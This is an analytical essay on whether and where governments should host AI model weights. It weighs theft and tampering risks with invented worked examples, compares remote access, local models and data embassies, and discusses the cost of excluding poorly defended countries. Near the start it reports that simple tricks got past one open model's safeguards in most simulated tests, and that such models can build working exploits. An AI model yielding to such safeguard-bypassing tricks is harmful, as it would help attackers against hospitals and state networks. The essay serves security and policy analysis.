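An average score can hide a large difference between models in one dangerous skill. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Kimi K3, which was about to become an open model, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 achieved it for none, but still scored 32% overall because it got partway on many of the flaws.

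That gap closed quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai finished GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to build sophisticated ones. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells models with safeguards, but CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 as highly capable.

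The record doesn't show that dangerous abilities always take longer to spread. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. The better reason for caution is that the delay before open models catch up depends on what their developers choose to release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. Two weeks is too short to make much difference to where a model should be hosted, but a developer that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon might never release it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. If open developers withhold models with this ability, a stolen closed model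 could stay dangerous for years.

Some harm also comes too fast for the delay to matter, as when a thief shuts down a hospital network in the first week.

### Three worked cases

All the numbers below are invented. Each case changes one assumption to see whether the answer changes with it.

| | Frontier model with strong cyber abilities | Mid-sized model fine-tuned on tax records | Open-weight model in a hospital |
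|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative | Remote access | The same model without the tax records | Remote access to a closed model |
| Added benefit per year | $5 million | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Added chance of harm per year | 1% (theft) | 5% (theft) | 1% (tampering) |
| Loss | $2 billion | $60 million | $2 million |
| Chance × loss | $20 million | $3 million | $20,000 |
| Host it there? | No | No | Yes |
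| Changed assumption | An open model matches it, so the loss falls to $100 million | A separate cloud region cuts the chance to 0.5% | Nobody checks the files, so the chance rises to 10% |
| New chance × loss | $1 million | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Host it there now? | Yes | Yes | No |

In the frontier case, the government can solve the problem by using the model remotely for some months, then hosting it locally once open models have caught up. It could also try to make the site safer, but the chance of theft would have to fall below 0.25% a year, and it would be impractical to run enough break-in tests to confirm that it had. Some developers may refuse local hosting even when the calculation favors it on average, because the rare bad outcome could be disastrous.

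In the second case, a tax office wants a model that spots suspicious returns and plans to run it in the shared state data center. The base model is worth little to a thief, but the records of citizens' incomes and debts are worth a lot. Better open models don't make those records less valuable, so the loss from a theft doesn't shrink with time. The decision therefore depends on where the model runs. The break-even chance of theft is 3.3% a year, and the chance in a separately run cloud region inside the country is well below that.

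This case assumes that the tax records are stored more securely than the model. If the office keeps them unencrypted in the same state data center, an intruder would take the records directly, and the theft of the weights would add little to the loss.

Theft of the hospital's model doesn't matter, because anyone can download it. The danger is that someone alters the hospital's copy, so tampering replaces theft in the formula. The hospital can guard against this cheaply by having a technician regularly compare the cryptographic hash of its weight file with the one the developer published. If nobody does this, remote access is the better choice, because an altered model could give wrong doses for weeks before a doctor noticed.

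### The alternatives and what they cost

A government that decides against hosting closed frontier weights has at least five other options. One is a data embassy, a site abroad where a country keeps its data under its own law.

| Alternative | Latency | Privacy | Outages | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access from a stronger site | Usually a fraction of a second | Files leave the country | Stops when the international line fails | The developer or its government can cut it off |
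| Smaller local model | Very low on suitable hardware | Files stay | Needs only local power and network | On the supplier for updates, if the model is closed |
| Open weights run locally | Very low, but large models need many chips | Files stay | Needs only local power and network | Nobody can withdraw the copy, but new versions may stop |
| Sealed machine | Very low | Files stay, if the supplier's software sends nothing out | Stops if the seal trips or the key can't renew | On the supplier for keys, repairs and updates |
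| Data embassy | Similar to remote access | Files go abroad but stay under national law | Stops when the line fails, but survives a disaster at home | On the country where the site stands |

Latency is a weak reason to host a language model locally. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip to a site 5,000 kilometers away takes about 50 milliseconds. Indirect cable routes and network equipment might double that. A nurse who already waits ten seconds for a summary won't notice the difference. A geostationary satellite link adds about half a second, which is awkward in a spoken conversation but fine for text.

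A smaller model produces somewhat worse results. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. For summarizing patient files, last year's best model may be good enough. The ministry can test this by running both models on old cases and having doctors compare the results without knowing which model produced them.

Full-size open models are closer to the frontier and can be cheap to run. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. A hospital that ran an open model on its own chips could easily pay more per task if the chips were often idle. It would also need someone to install the model, patch the software around it and decide when to replace it.

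A sealed machine on the ministry's premises makes sense mainly for models whose theft would do moderate harm, because the ministry has unlimited time alone with the hardware. The supplier also has to choose between a machine that stops whenever it can't reach the key service and one that keeps working offline, which a thief could run for months.

Estonia has the best-known data embassy. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without permission. The health ministry could put its patient files and the model at a similar site. The files would stay under national law, and the weights would be in a country with stronger police and a better power supply. Lawmakers would first have to agree that such a site counts as domestic, and the two governments would have to negotiate a treaty, which could take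 years.

A data embassy also makes it harder for the developer to have a theft investigated, because its immunity keeps out the host country's police unless the ministry's government lets them in. The developer should therefore ask for a promise of police access in the agreement. It should also run the serving machines itself so that the ministry's weak accounts don't have access to the files abroad.

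*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that "Sovereignty is not control over physical location, but continuity under crisis." It cites a 2021 fire at a French data center that destroyed the data of thousands of customers because there was no backup elsewhere. It also blames the UAE's data residency rules for limiting how far AWS could use other countries to reduce the disruption from the Iranian strikes. A ministry could accept this argument for keeping backups abroad and still want its daily service hosted at home.

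These options can also be combined. The ministry in the running example would probably do best with an open or smaller model inside the country for patient files, and remote access to a frontier model for questions that contain no patient details, such as how two drugs interact. If the internet connection fails or a foreign government cuts off access, the clinics lose the frontier model but can keep working with the local one.

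### What exclusion costs

Governments that lose out under such a calculation have good reason to object. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A rule that keeps the best models out of poorly defended countries would mainly burden countries that are already behind in AI use.

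It would also leave them dependent on decisions made elsewhere. CNAS reports that in February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration to pursue AI sovereignty, which it defined as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. Four months later, the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that the episode showed even allies that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight.

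RUSI expects countries that feel shut out to turn to open models and Chinese suppliers. It notes that Singapore's national program builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to African and Latin American customers. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language model projects that disclosed how they were building their model, 23 were already using an existing open one for at least part of the work.

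The most troubling drawback of withholding models from countries with weak cyber defenses is that it can make those countries less secure. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A country whose ministries run unpatched servers needs such help more than most. Open models can fill part of the gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in.

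A country can use a model without holding its weights. The defenders Anthropic chose found those vulnerabilities through controlled access, and a national response team in Nairobi or San José could work the same way. A decision not to store weights in a country therefore doesn't justify denying its defenders access to the model.

Poorly defended countries would also suffer from a theft, because criminals with a stolen hacking model would look for easy targets. A critic of open releases told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital can't. The ministries that patch last are hurt most when models get better at turning published fixes into working attacks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox fixes before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

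Switching suppliers doesn't end dependence either. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. Lawfare compares these models with the telecom networks that Chinese companies built abroad. Ethiopia, which had such a network, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect, because a government can keep a downloaded model forever and run it on anyone's chips. But it will want the next version, and CNAS sees China's draft export controls as a possible retreat from open releases. American open models are currently about three months behind Chinese ones, going by Raschka's figures.

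This reply is convincing for the few models whose theft would be very damaging. It is much weaker as a defense of broad restrictions, and it depends on governments having reliable remote access, which is hard to promise after the events of June 2026. CNAS sensibly proposes closed frontier models for trusted markets and well-tested open models for countries that want more control. It also wants the American AI Exports Program to help pay for confidential computing, which some countries can't afford. CNAS wants American companies to win these markets, so its advice isn't neutral, but buyers and sellers mostly share the same interests on this point.

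CNAS's suggestion to deploy through local partners conflicts with good security. It praises an American company that deployed its AI infrastructure in Honduras through Hondutel, the state telecom company. A local partner gives the host country a real share in the project, and Hondutel gave the company access to the government. But a local partner can also expose the model to the state's own networks and administrators. A developer can involve local firms in building applications, training staff and supporting the clinics without giving them administrator rights on the serving machines.

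### Paying for better defenses

A developer or a donor government could also pay to strengthen a weak site instead of avoiding it. In the tax example, suppose aid cut the yearly chance of theft at the state data center from 5% to 2%. The expected loss would fall to $1.2 million a year, below the $2 million benefit, so hosting the model there would be worth $800,000 a year. Moving it to the separate region would be worth $1.7 million a year. If only the model is considered, moving it is better unless the move costs at least $900,000 a year more than the aid. But the aid would also protect payrolls, hospitals and everything else on the network, which may be worth far more than the model.

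There is little good evidence on whether foreign aid for cyber defense works. In 2023 the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million to strengthen its defenses after the attacks on its ministries. When ransomware hit the state fuel company in late 2024, the company kept selling fuel by processing sales manually. That was a much milder outcome than the 2022 shutdown of customs and health records, but the attackers and the target were different, so the aid may not be the reason.

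Aid to a single site is easier to judge. The developer can hire testers to break in before the money is spent and again a year later, and compare how long the testers went unnoticed each time. It could pay for a night shift, a backup site and faster patching, and stop paying if the results don't improve. Basic measures deserve priority. RUSI worries that attention to frontier models may leave measures such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing neglected, and the intruders in most of the government breaches would have had to overcome these.

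Trained staff may leave for better-paid jobs, so a donor should expect to pay for years of salaries as well as training. Aid is therefore a poor way to bring a frontier model into a country quickly, because open models will probably have caught up with it before the new team is ready. Aid is better suited to protecting weights fine-tuned on tax or medical records, because those records stay sensitive for decades.
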